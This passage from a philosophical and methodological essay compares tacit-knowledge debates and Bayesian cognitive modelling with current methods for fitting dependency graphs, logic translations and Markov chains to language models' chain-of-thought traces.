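Davies also saw that patterns of loss can mislead. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes his counterexample, a speaker who stores all 100 meanings separately, as T1 requires, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. The cells need two kinds of nutrient to survive. If the supply lines happen to run along the rows and columns, a blocked line makes the speaker lose the meaning of every sentence containing a particular name or predicate. These losses match those of a T2 speaker, but this speaker has no state that carries the information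 that *a* denotes John. The supply lines affect whether a cell survives regardless of the meaning it stores.

To fix this, Davies looks at how the speaker revises her understanding. Suppose she discovers that she was wrong about *a* and that *Fa* is about Harry's brother. A T2 speaker changes one state, which also changes her understanding of the other nine sentences containing *a*. But in the grid, correcting the cell for *Fa* leaves the cells for those nine sentences unchanged.

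Revision can also distinguish T2 from a third theory, T3, which builds the rule of composition into each predicate's axiom instead of stating it separately. T3's axiom for *F* is that a sentence made of *F* and a name is true if and only if the object the name denotes is bald. T3 therefore has 20 axioms to T2's 21, and Davies asked in the title of his 1987 paper whether a 5% difference can matter. If speakers started using the same 100 sentences to talk about yesterday rather than today, a T2 speaker could adapt by revising her one rule of composition, while a T3 speaker would have to revise all ten predicate axioms.

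*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that revision is safe from a cleverer version of the nutrient story, since Davies doesn't fully explain what it is for a state to carry information. Extra wiring in the grid could copy each correction to the right nine cells, but it would have to register what the speaker had learned about *a* and apply it to sentences with different predicates. The grid would then contain something that plays the same role as T2's axiom for *a*, and it would be odd to insist that it still ran on T1 alone.

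Suppose the evidence shows that one state lies behind all ten sentences about John. Wright's main objection is that T1 plus a causal statement ("a single state is involved in all the sentences that contain *a*") would account for the same evidence, so he asks why anyone should adopt T2. The added statement doesn't mention meaning or denotation. Wright also notes that Evans counts 20 states for a theory with 21 axioms, so nothing in the speaker corresponds to the rule of composition, which T2 needs.

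The philosopher Alexander Miller replies that if a theory has to deliver the right meanings to be satisfactory, it is a theory of meaning. Wright's objection still has some force, but it applies more to the label than to the structure. Wright accepts that data on learning and loss would be highly significant, and the amended T1 has the same pattern of shared causes as T2. In the Rex example, a researcher might find one hidden state that affects every answer that depends on Rex being a B. This would establish a common cause, but the researcher would need further evidence to call it a representation of "Rex is a B" rather than, say, a flag for a familiar pair of words.

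Evans did not think that speakers believe the axioms. A person who believes that a food is poisonous can use the belief to avoid the food, to protect her family or to murder someone. Tacit knowledge of an axiom is used only to speak and understand the language. The causal claim does not require belief in this fuller sense.

Davies defined tacit knowledge and denied that neural networks could have it. His conditions include causal systematicity, which means that a common mechanism produces all the responses that a rule covers. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. That argument concerns language models in general, and whether a given model has tacit knowledge of a given rule depends on what happens inside that model.

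### Putnam's argument about implementation

Evans and Davies assume that there is a fact about which internal states a speaker has. Hilary Putnam challenged that assumption in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), where he argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. A physical system implements the automaton if its physical states correspond to the machine's states in the right way, so whether Putnam's claim holds depends on which correspondences count as right.

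Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock sits in a field for seven minutes. The rock is exposed to light, gravity and changes in temperature, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We can label its conditions during the seven minutes s₁, s₂, …, s₇, and define A as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, and the laws of physics carry it from each condition to the next, so it has implemented the automaton. Grouping the same seven conditions differently would make it implement some other automaton.

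This automaton has no inputs or outputs. A rock can't imitate a machine that answers questions, because a rock produces no answers. For machines with inputs and outputs, Putnam argues that any system implements every automaton that shares its outward behaviour. If he is right, describing a system's internal organisation adds nothing to a description of what the system does.

The same trick works on a language model. Suppose the analyst's algorithm passes through three states: "premises read", "Rex is a B" and "Rex is a C". The network's hidden states at three successive layers are three different lists of numbers. If the analyst may attach the labels to these lists after the run is finished, the network passes through the three states in the right order, but so would almost any other network.

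### Chalmers's reply

David Chalmers answers in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's mapping covers only what actually happened, while an automaton's rule also covers what would happen from every state the machine could be in. If the rock had been slightly warmer at the start, it would have been in none of the conditions s₁ to s₇, and Putnam's definitions of A and B would not have applied to it. Chalmers holds that a system implements an automaton only if the system would also have made the right transitions from the states it never entered.

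He then shows that this is still too weak. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that reliably passes through a series of new states, and a dial, a part that stays in whichever position it starts in. Let each dial position stand for a different starting state of the automaton. If the automaton would go from state P to Q to R, the analyst counts "dial at 1, first tick" as P, "dial at 1, second tick" as Q, and "dial at 1, third tick" as R, and fills in the other positions in the same way. The system would then have made the right transitions from any starting state, although it consists only of a ticking clock and a dial that never moves.

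Chalmers therefore replaces the automaton's single overall state with a list of component states, and the rule gives the next value of each component from the current values of the components. In a physical implementation, each component must correspond to its own part of the system, and the parts must affect each other as the rule specifies for every combination of values. Twenty components that are each on or off have 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million. A run of 100 steps passes through at most 100 of them, so a mapping made to fit that run leaves the requirement unmet for nearly all combinations.

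In the Rex example, one component might hold what the network has inferred about Rex, such as that he is a B or a D, and another might hold the rule about Bs. If the network derives its conclusion step by step, changing either component alone must have the right effect on that conclusion. Attaching three labels to three successive layers doesn't show what effect such changes would have.

The reply is persuasive, but it depends on limiting what counts as a component. Chalmers suggests that each component should occupy a distinct region of the system. This is natural for a machine made of gears or switches, but a neural network may spread one variable over thousands of numbers and use the same numbers for other variables. If any function of the hidden state can count as a component, the triviality returns. A recent theorem confirms this by showing that any network can be mapped to any algorithm.

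Chalmers accepts that a system can implement more than one computation. A computer running a chess program, for example, also implements the simpler automata that make up its parts. He concludes only that a system does not implement every computation, which is enough to answer Putnam but allows several true descriptions.

Balcarras (2023), in *Functionalism and tacit knowledge of grammar*, considers the view that knowing a grammar tacitly means having a brain state that implements the grammar and plays the right causal role. He argues that a speaker who meets these conditions for one grammar also meets them for many others, including some that give words different meanings and divide sentences into different parts. This goes further than Quine's worry, which was about rival grammars that allow the same sentences. Balcarras concludes that either Chomsky's followers are wrong to suppose that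 tacit knowledge of grammar fixes what a speaker's words mean, or such knowledge is something other than a computational state with a causal role. He prefers the first conclusion but does not claim to have established it.

### Dennett's real patterns

Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) takes a position between the view that a formal description is true only if its parts exist inside the system and the view that it is merely a useful fiction. The paper is mainly about belief. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are sentence-like structures in the brain, while Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to show that there are no beliefs. Dennett thinks that beliefs are real in the way that patterns are real.

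He illustrates this with pictures made of black and white dots, each of which shows the same row of black bars with a different amount of noise. Take a picture of 900 dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, a bit being one yes-or-no answer. The alternative is to describe the bars briefly and then list the dots that break the pattern. If noise has flipped a share p of the dots, the list of exceptions takes about 900 × H(p) bits, where

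H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With 1% of the dots flipped, listing the exceptions takes about 73 bits, so describing the bars saves a great deal. At 25%, the list takes about 730 bits, which is still a saving if the description of the bars is short enough. At 50%, it takes the full 900, so describing the bars saves nothing. Dennett holds that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data more efficient than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it. Such a pattern also supports predictions, since someone who has seen the bars can guess the next dot correctly more often than not.

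By this standard, Putnam's grouping of the rock's states is not a real pattern. The definitions of A and B only list the states the rock went through, so they compress nothing and can't be used to predict the rock's state in the eighth minute.

In Evans's example, however, T2 compresses T1's full list of 100 axioms to 21. By Dennett's standard, the pattern T2 describes is therefore really there in the speaker's understanding, even if she stores 100 separate meanings in Davies's grid. This standard rules out arbitrary descriptions, so it supports a strong form of the descriptive claim. It leaves the causal claim open because it does not show what produced the behaviour.

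Dennett also accepts that two different patterns can be real in the same data. One observer may use a simple description and accept many exceptions, while another uses a more complicated description with fewer. Both can make money by betting on their predictions, and they will sometimes bet against each other. Dennett says there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described a person's real beliefs. This is easier to accept for beliefs, which people ascribe based on behaviour, than for a proof that is supposed to describe steps in a computation. If two observers disagree about whether the network computed "Rex is a B" on the way to its answer, an intervention on the network might show that one of them is wrong.

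### Bayesian models of the mind

Psychologists have had this argument about real data. Since the 1990s, many of them have modelled perception and judgement as Bayesian inference. A Bayesian model of a person consists of a prior over possible states of the world, a likelihood (how probable the evidence is in each state) and often a utility function (how good or bad each response is). The model predicts what an ideal reasoner with these components would do, and people often do something close to it.

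Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2012) that researchers can change a Bayesian model's priors, likelihoods and utility functions in so many arbitrary ways that the model can account for any data. They added that Bayesian models rarely predict data better than simpler non-Bayesian ones. Matt Jones and Bradley Love had argued in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011) that many modellers neither measured the environment that was supposed to supply the priors nor committed to a mechanism, which left little to constrain the models.

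The mathematics bears out part of the charge. When an ideal reasoner has seen data d, she chooses the action a that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ P(h) × P(d | h) × L(a, h)

The sum runs over every hypothesis h, and L(a, h) is the loss from taking action a when h is true. Now multiply each P(h) by some positive number c(h) and divide each L(a, h) by the same number. The two changes cancel, so the choice stays the same. (The new priors may need rescaling to add up to 1, but that changes every action's total by the same factor.)

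For example, suppose one person gives rain a prior probability of 20% and considers getting wet four times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing. Another gives rain a prior probability of 50% and considers the two outcomes equally bad. If they read the same clouds in the same way, they will take an umbrella on exactly the same days, so no one could tell from any number of their choices who had which prior. As with T1 and T2, the two descriptions agree on every possible case, so fixing the model in advance does not remove the ambiguity.

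The size-weight illusion illustrates this flexibility. When people lift two objects of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier. If people have a prior that larger objects weigh more, a Bayesian model predicts the opposite, so researchers called the illusion "anti-Bayesian". *The Size-Weight Illusion is not anti-Bayesian after all* (Megan Peters, Wei Ji Ma and Ladan Shams, 2016) reproduces the illusion with a model in which people also infer the objects' densities. The model made a new prediction, which the researchers tested and confirmed. A critic could call the model a just-so story, but there would be no particular reason to expect a story made only to fit the old result to pass that test.

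Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater, Dennis Norris and Alexandre Pouget replied to Bowers and Davis in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs* (2012) by distinguishing the Bayesian framework from the particular models built within it. The framework is flexible, like a programming language, and experiments are unlikely to refute it, but a particular model with a stated prior and likelihood makes predictions that can fail.

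Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum had already shown how to take the choice of prior out of the modeller's hands in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006). They asked people questions such as how much a film would earn in total, given what it had earned so far, and took the priors from real records. Suppose that the number of films with a total of T falls off in proportion to T^(−γ), and that someone is equally likely to ask at any point in a film's earnings. The chance that the total exceeds x, given earnings of t so far, is then (t/x)^γ. Setting this to one half gives the middle estimate:

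x = 2^(1/γ) × t

With γ at 1.5, the best guess for a film's total earnings is about 1.6 times its earnings so far, whether it has made $10 million or $100 million. Human lifespans are closer to a bell curve, so the best guess for a man's age at death should hardly change whether he is now 20 or 50. People's typical answers followed the expected shape for most questions. A model with one all-purpose prior could not have fitted both films and lifespans.

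This is much better evidence than a fit with an adjustable prior, but it still concerns people's answers rather than the process behind them. Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei (2008) showed that the same averages could come from a group of people who each remembered only a few cases and applied a simple rule to them, without needing to know the whole distribution or calculate with it. This finding is compatible with the view of Griffiths and his co-authors, who present Bayesian models mainly as accounts of what problem the mind solves and what a good solution looks like, and don't claim that the mind calculates as the theorist does.

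In *A Realist Perspective on Bayesian Cognitive Science* (2020), the philosopher Michael Rescorla argues that the best explanation for the success of well-tested Bayesian models is that they are approximately true. On this view, people really have unconscious degrees of confidence and update them roughly as the models describe. The rival view, instrumentalism, is that people merely behave *as if* they did. Rescorla thinks realism better explains what happens when experience changes a prior. If the prior is a real state, changing it should affect every task in which the person uses it. An instrumentalist can put the new prior into the model for each task, but has no reason to expect the same new prior to work for all of them.

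Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst (2004) found a change of this kind. People usually assume that light comes from above, and use this to tell bumps from dents in a shaded picture. After touching objects whose shapes implied a different direction of light, participants saw new pictures differently, and the change carried over to another visual task. This resembles Davies's test of revision, in which a correction to one sentence about John spreads to the other nine. The carry-over is good evidence that both tasks use a common state, but that state could be a single stored direction of light, with no probabilities attached.

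Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian (2009) proposed a sharper test, similar to Evans's test of learning. A person who practises long enough could behave like a Bayesian by memorising the best response to each combination of prior and evidence, as a T1 speaker memorises sentences. So the experimenter trains people on some combinations and then gives them a new one made from familiar parts. A real Bayesian should respond correctly at once, while someone who had only memorised responses would have to learn the new combination.

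Reneta Kiryakova and colleagues (2020) ran a version of the test in which people looked for a hidden target. Participants first learned where targets tended to appear, and later saw a visual cue that was less reliable than any they had seen before. A Bayesian would immediately rely less on the new cue. In the first experiment, participants did not rely on it significantly less. In another experiment, the experimenters told participants how widely the targets were spread. These participants did rely less on the new cue, but the reduction was still well short of the ideal.

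## Formal models fitted to the written chain of thought

Psychologists who fit Bayesian models to people usually see only what each person chose or guessed. Researchers who study language models also have the written chain of thought, which can run to hundreds of sentences for a single answer. A longer record provides more chances to detect that a formal model is wrong, but the analyst must also make more decisions before fitting one.

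Suppose a language model has to find the combined size of two baseball teams and writes: "Carlton has 13 players. Zeke has 7 more, so 13 + 7 = 20. Together they have 13 + 20 = 33." An analyst splits this text into steps, in this case the three sentences. She labels each step by type, perhaps one "setup" and two "calculations", and links it to the earlier steps it relies on. She then fits a statistical model to the labels, or checks whether each step follows from the earlier steps linked to it.

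She could reasonably have made any of these decisions differently. *PRISM* (Chang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) starts a new step at each blank line, whereas *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) treats every sentence as a step. *PRISM* uses four step types, while *MR-Align* (2025) uses fifteen and allows one piece of text to have several. To link steps, *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses GPT-5 to identify the earlier steps that a given step directly relies on. GPT-5 can judge which premises the step needs, but it has no access to what the network used when generating the step.

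### Dependency graphs

A dependency graph shows steps or results as nodes, with an arrow from each node to the ones that rely on it. Researchers usually require it to be a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting node, because a step should not depend on its own conclusion.

In *KisMATH*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for 1,671 mathematics problems, 983 from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, and the rest from two harder sets, MATH500 and AIME. The nodes are mathematical expressions rather than sentences. A program starts at the final answer and searches backwards for expressions that are identical to it or share a part with it. It repeats the search from each match until it reaches the question, then reverses the arrows. In the baseball trace, the answer 33 matches "13 + 20 = 33", which matches "13 +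 7 = 20" because both contain 20.

This rule matches numerals rather than the quantities they stand for. In one problem, Rose buys 12 onions and 4 potatoes, which is four times as many items as Sophia buys. The trace adds 12 + 4 = 16 and divides by 4, so Sophia bought 4. The rule draws an arrow from the sum 12 + 4 straight to the answer, only because Rose bought 4 potatoes and Sophia bought 4 items. The AIME graphs average about 51 nodes and 567 arrows, or 11 per node, and some of those arrows probably come from similar coincidences.

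Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *DAG-MATH*, have the language model produce its own graph by prompting it to write a justification, a list of earlier steps and a conclusion for every step. The 2,894 graphs that met their standards average only about 1.3 arrows per node. The two projects use different problems and different kinds of node, but much of the gap must come from how each defines a link.

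Zhang and colleagues call a graph *logically closed* if every node except the final answer has at least one arrow leaving it, so no step goes unused. They count a trace as "perfect reasoning" if its graph is logically closed and its answer is correct. The perfect reasoning rate is the fraction of traces that meet both conditions.

The perfect reasoning rate can be far below the share of correct answers. For example, a problem might have two ten-step routes from the same starting point, one to the right answer and one to a wrong one. If a model repeatedly picks a route at random and takes its next step, it will reach the right answer first half the time, but its chance of doing so without taking any steps on the wrong route is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. On the 2025 AIME problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash without its extended thinking mode gave correct answers 52.4% of the time, but its perfect reasoning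 rate was 17.0%. With thinking switched on, the figures were 64.0% and 35.9%.

Zhang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that models often search for an answer rather than infer it, but this interpretation goes beyond what closure measures. A careful solution can fail the test because it includes a check that finds no error and that no later step uses. A model can also pass by guessing the answer and then writing a justification with no unnecessary steps. The trace about Rex is logically closed under all three mechanisms. Zhang and colleagues also assess only the solution presented to the user, not the exploratory thinking before it, and that solution may be a tidy write-up of an answer the model had already reached.

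They tested whether the graphs depend on which model extracts them. The models' own parsing and parsing by other models gave similar graphs, and an overall score that gradually relaxes the closure requirement stayed between 23.8% and 25.5%. This is good evidence for the descriptive claim that closure is a stable property of the written solution.

### What KisMATH measured

Saha and colleagues make a bolder claim, that models "internally realize structures similar to our graphs". Their graphs describe reasoning traces written by OpenAI's o3. They kept the traces with correct answers and gave them to 15 other models from the Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They didn't test the claim on o3 itself, so the experiments concern how other models process o3's text.

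In the first experiment, the researchers blocked attention to every reasoning expression in the graph, so no other token could draw information from them. They measured the entropy of the first token of the answer, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. Entropy rose in every model. For the largest DeepSeek model, it went from 0.02 to 3.92 on GSM8K.

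This is an intervention, so it can support the causal claim that the models use the expressions in a trace when they predict the answer. But one of those expressions is "13 + 20 = 33" or its equivalent, which contains the answer. A model that ignored the rest of the working and copied the last number would also become uncertain when that number was blocked. A second experiment blocked only the expressions along one path from question to answer, and entropy rose again. The last expression on every such path matches the answer by construction, so copying could explain at least part of this result too.

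Saha and colleagues also compared hiding the expressions with hiding everything else in the trace. On GSM8K, hiding the expressions changed 70.9% of answers on average, and hiding the rest changed 10.3%. On the harder problems, the two effects usually did not differ significantly. For example, Qwen 3 32B changed its answer on 13% of AIME problems without the expressions and on 12% without the other text. Saha and colleagues suggest that the words between the formulas carry part of the deduction in harder solutions. If so, the graphs leave out text that the models use to reach their answers.

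The claim about internal structure rests mainly on another experiment. For a path of expressions r₁, r₂, …, r_μ, Saha and colleagues calculate

P(path) = P(r₁ | all text before r₁) × … × P(r_μ | all text before r_μ)

They compare this with the probability of the same number of tokens picked at random from the same trace, excluding expressions in the graph. With one exception (Llama 3.3 70B on AIME), every model gave a large share of the paths a higher probability than any of the random selections.

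Matching the number of tokens is a sensible precaution, but the random tokens come largely from the prose between formulas. The number after "13 + 20 =" is much easier to predict than the next word of a sentence, so the paths would have an advantage even if no model represented any links. The formula also doesn't use the arrows. Each expression's probability depends on all the text before it, so redrawing the arrows at random would leave every probability unchanged. A fairer test would compare linked and unlinked expressions from the same trace.

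KisMATH supports a descriptive claim about o3's mathematical writing and a modest causal claim that other models rely on the formulas in a trace they are given. The models may also represent the dependencies between those formulas, but the experimental results would have been much the same if they didn't.

### Graphs of visited clusters

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Reasoning*, build a graph from a model's hidden states. They average the hidden states over each line of a trace and group these averages by similarity into 200 clusters, which are the graph's nodes. An arrow runs from each line's cluster to the next line's. Some clusters are easy to interpret, such as one for multiplications and another for lines that begin "Wait".

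Minegishi and colleagues compared a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with the base model Qwen2.5-32B. The reasoning model's graphs contained more cycles, with about five returns to the same cluster per problem. They also had larger diameters (the longest of the shortest routes between two nodes). The researchers interpret these differences as broader exploration and more rechecking.

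Length alone could produce some of this, because reasoning models write longer traces, and longer traces have more chances to return to an earlier cluster. If a trace moved at random among 200 clusters, always to a different one from the last, about 17% of ten-step traces would return to an earlier cluster, compared with more than 99% of fifty-step traces. The right control is a random walk of the same length as each trace. Diameter also grows if the numbers in a layer are larger, because Minegishi and colleagues measure each arrow by the distance between two cluster centres.

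The clusters come from hidden states, so they might support a claim about what can be decoded from those states. The arrows record only the order of the lines, so a loop in the graph doesn't show that the later line depended on the earlier one.

### Translation into logic

Logic allows a stricter check on the links, because a program can test whether a step follows from its premises. In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025) reviewed 81 papers on automatic translation into formal languages. They define formalisation relative to a criterion for when an informal and a formal expression mean the same thing, and they note that one text can have several formalisations that meet it, as Tanswell argued about informal proofs.

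Many projects translate text into Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal derivations. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) gives the example of a blue cat and a rule that anyone who is blue is nice. In logical notation, these premises become Blue(cat) and ∀x (Blue(x) → Nice(x)), and the statement to prove is Nice(cat). In one version of the method, a model is prompted to translate the problem without proving anything or predicting the answer, and the proof is left to a second stage. This makes it harder for the model to choose premises by working backwards from the desired conclusion.

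For algebra, *Safe* (2025) turns each transformation into a small theorem, with the formula before the change as the premise and the formula after it as the conclusion. The translator may mark a step as needing no check or as one Lean can't handle, so a trace can receive a verdict even though some of its steps are unverified.

Ordinary arguments leave more unsaid, and the translating system often has to supply it. *VeriCoT* (2025) turns each step into a formula and uses a solver to check whether it follows from what the trace has already established. If it doesn't, the system looks for extra premises, from the context or common sense, that would make it follow. *SymDiag* (2026) first restates a step in stricter terms, with its scope made explicit, and then translates it into the logic programming language Prolog. For the sentence about the buffet, this would mean deciding whether everyone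 ate the same dish. Both methods help find bad arguments, but, as with Naproche, what the program adds may not have been part of the original reasoning.

A check can also fail because the translation is wrong. *FaithformBench* (2026) uses steps whose validity is known, such as "a > b and b > c, so a > c". Lean can verify a proof or a refutation of a formal statement. If it verifies a refutation of the statement translated from a valid step, the translation must be wrong. In an ordinary trace, the step itself may be invalid, so a refutation does not show whether the writer or the translator made the mistake.

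Saparov and He avoided this problem by using machine-readable sentences. They found that the GPT-3 models of 2022 usually made valid individual deductions, but when several valid deductions were available, the models often chose one that did not lead to the goal. The newer systems extend the method to freely written text, but their translation is less reliable. In both cases, a successful check shows that the text contains a valid argument.

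### Traces as probabilistic programs

Logic treats each step as either established or not, but a probabilistic program can express how likely the step is to be true. *CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs*, by Richardson, Feng and colleagues, introduces Copper, a small language that represents each step as a yes-or-no variable with a probability. "If" statements record which steps depend on which, and the program returns an answer or an error.

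Their opening example asks whether the members of The Police could make lawful arrests. The trace states that they were musicians, that only law enforcement officers make lawful arrests, and that the answer is therefore no. The language model gave these steps likelihoods of 0.86, 0.96 and 0.53. The program returns "no" only if all three variables are true, which has a probability of

0.86 × 0.96 × 0.53 ≈ 0.44

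The remaining 0.56 is the probability of an error. Using the confidence levels that the model stated in words instead of the likelihoods, the same program gives 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.50.

Richardson and colleagues use the language to show a flaw in scoring traces by likelihood. When asked whether a sea kayak fits into a normal car, a model wrote three steps for "no", with likelihoods of 0.839, 0.99 and 0.951, and two for "yes", with likelihoods of 0.921 and 0.92. The average is slightly higher for "no", but the product is higher for "yes" (0.85 versus 0.79). Multiplication penalises the longer argument for its extra step. Likelihood also measures how predictable a sentence is, so a true statement in unusual words can score lower than a familiar false one.

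Copper makes such assumptions visible. Richardson and colleagues offer it as a way to represent and analyse traces, and they are already using it to design prompts that produce more robust answers. The program does not require the network to have multiplied the three numbers or to have treated the steps as separate claims.

### Chains of step types

Other researchers ignore the content of the steps and model only the order of their types. In a first-order Markov chain, the probability of the next type depends only on the current type. The analyst estimates P(B after A) by counting how often B follows A and dividing by the number of times anything follows A. A second-order chain uses the last two types.

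Chang and colleagues fitted such chains to traces from four open reasoning models, on mathematics, science and general questions. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, labelled each step as setup, computation, checking or final answer. Another computation step followed 71.5% of computation steps, and another checking step followed 43.8% of checking steps. In traces with wrong answers, checking followed computation 4.1 percentage points more often than in correct ones, and computation followed checking 5.9 points less often. Chang and colleagues describe the failed traces as trapped in verification. But the checking may not cause the wrong answers, since hard problems could cause both.

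*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) reports that models without reasoning training mostly move straight ahead to carrying out a solution, while reasoning models loop between exploring and checking.

The first-order assumption fails for Chang and colleagues' labels. Computation leads to checking 14.7% of the time overall, but 27.1% of the time if the step before the computation was itself a check. They compared chains of different orders using the Bayesian information criterion,

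BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where k is the number of adjustable probabilities, n is the number of observations and L is the probability that the fitted chain gives the data. A lower score is better, so a more complicated chain has to earn its extra parameters. With four labels, a first-order chain has 12 adjustable probabilities and a second-order chain has 48. The second-order chain had the lowest score.

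A hidden Markov model adds an unseen layer. The word "hidden" here refers to a variable in the analyst's statistical model, called a latent state, and has nothing to do with the network's hidden states. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026), a tutorial on records of people taking tests, sets out the standard form. Each latent state S_t depends only on the one before, and each observed action y_t depends only on the current latent state:

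P(S, y) = P(S₁) P(y₁ | S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) P(y₂ | S₂) × …

The analyst chooses the number of latent states by comparing how well each version fits and how easy it is to interpret. Swapping the states' names leaves the fit unchanged, so a name such as "verification" comes from the analyst's reading of the actions the state tends to produce.

In one sense every language model is a Markov chain. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, points out that the next token depends only on the text within the model's window, so each possible window can count as a state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, the number of states has about 4,700 digits. Højer argues from this that such models reproduce regularities in their training data and do not reason. The argument depends on his further premise that training does not enforce logic, because a computer running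 a theorem prover also moves between memory states by fixed rules. A chain over four step types rests on a much stronger assumption, that the type of the next step depends only on the type of the current one, and the 27.1% figure shows that this can be wrong.

### Twelve steps, two models

Suppose an analyst labels each step of a trace D if it derives something and C if it checks something, and gets

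D D C D D C D D C D D C

Eight of the Ds have a successor, which is D four times and C four times. A first-order chain therefore estimates P(C after D) = 4/8 = 0.5. Three of the Cs have a successor, always D, so P(D after C) = 1. The probability of the sequence after its first label is

(1/2)⁸ × 1³ = 1/256

A rival model that always repeats D, D, C gives the same labels a probability of 1, so it looks 256 times better. But an analyst who can choose any cycle after seeing the trace can always achieve a probability of 1, because a twelve-step cycle can reproduce any sequence of twelve labels.

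Relabelling can change the winner. Say that step 6 checks a result by calculating it a second way. Under the labelling instructions in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a calculation that checks a result counts as verification, so the step remains a C. Another labeller might go by the calculation itself and call it a D:

D D C D D **D** D D C D D C

Because of one debatable label, the better model, the three-step cycle, now gives the sequence a probability of 0. The refitted chain has P(C after D) = 3/9 and gives the sequence a probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or about 1/308.

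A finer set of labels produces a tie instead. If the first derivation in each group sets up an equation (S) and the second solves it (K), the original trace becomes S K C S K C S K C S K C. Each label now determines the next, so the first-order chain gives a probability of 1 as well. If each pair of derivations is treated as one step, the trace becomes D C D C D C D C, and the chain again gives a probability of 1.

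Even if everyone agreed on D D C, very different networks could have written it. One might count the derivations since the last check in its hidden states. Another might choose the next type of step from the last two. A third might copy the layout of a worked example in its prompt, and a fourth might check its work whenever its uncertainty was high, which on this problem happened every third step. The cycle fits the output of all four perfectly, so the fit is no evidence for one over another. None of them follows the process the chain describes, because the analyst added the letters afterwards and no network had them as input. A hidden Markov model with two latent states that write D and one that writes C would also fit perfectly, but its states would just be the three positions in the cycle, renamed.

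### Labellers, controls and unseen traces

When a language model labels the steps in a chain of thought, some of the order in the labels may come from the labeller rather than the text. For example, it could label an ambiguous sentence as a check because the sentence follows a calculation. The analyst can test for this by showing the labeller one step at a time in random order, then putting the labels back in sequence. A second labeller also helps, although two models trained on similar text may have the same bias.

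Shuffling the labels tests whether their order could be chance. Eight Ds and four Cs have 495 possible orders, and only one is D D C repeated four times, so chance is a poor explanation here. But a complete shuffle is easy to beat, because most explanatory writing starts with a setup and ends with a conclusion, whatever produced it. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) groups steps into clusters, finds that setup clusters tend to come first and synthesis clusters last, and takes such patterns as evidence of "meaningful reasoning phases" rather than noise. A stricter control would swap steps at the same position in different traces, such as the fifth step of one with the fifth step of another. This keeps the usual beginning, middle and end but breaks any dependence of a step on the one before it.

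GSM8K and MATH500 come with human-written solutions, which Saha and colleagues set aside in favour of o3's. If the same program found similar graphs in the human solutions, and the 15 models gave the paths in those graphs similarly high ranks, the results would reflect how people write mathematics as much as how o3 reasons. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) uses step types that the education researcher Alan Schoenfeld developed from hundreds of hours of recordings of students solving problems aloud. These types also fit a model's trace, which is some evidence that the text resembles human problem-solving, but a model that learned from human text could produce that resemblance without thinking as the students did.

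The best way to guard against a formal model that only fits old traces is to test it on new ones. *Taxi* (2026) does this for four AI agents that look for security flaws in computer code, and it sorts their actions into 29 types. On runs not used for fitting, knowing the current action reduced the uncertainty about the next from about 4.2 bits to 3.3, roughly from 18 equally likely options to 10. Also knowing the action before that reduced it by at most another 0.02 bits. The formal model therefore captures a real regularity in the agents' actions, though most of the uncertainty remains.

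One step of memory was enough with *Taxi*'s 29 types, while Chang and colleagues needed two steps with their four. The data are too different to compare directly, but S K C shows how finer labels can substitute for a longer memory. The length of memory that an analyst finds may therefore result from her choice of labels rather than from the network.

New traces can also rule out some mechanisms. On an easier problem, the network that checks its work when its confidence is low would probably depart from D D C. The networks that keep count or read back their last two steps would both continue the pattern, and no number of further traces like these would distinguish them.

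## Bayesian models fitted to a model's predictions

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every possible next token. An analyst can fit a formal model to these probabilities without splitting or labeling any text. If the task is simple enough, she can also calculate the ideal probabilities and compare the language model's with them directly.

Much of this work concerns in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. For instance, if a prompt lists some English words with their French translations and ends with a new English word, the model will often supply the French. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share. They argued that it learns to do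 this because its training documents are coherent over long stretches. When they trained small networks on artificial documents of this kind, both transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network) learned from examples in the prompt.

In Bayesian terms, each possible concept is a hypothesis h, and Bayes' theorem uses the examples D to turn its prior P(h) into a posterior P(h | D). The forecast for the next item averages over the hypotheses:

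P(next | D) = Σ P(next | h) × P(h | D)

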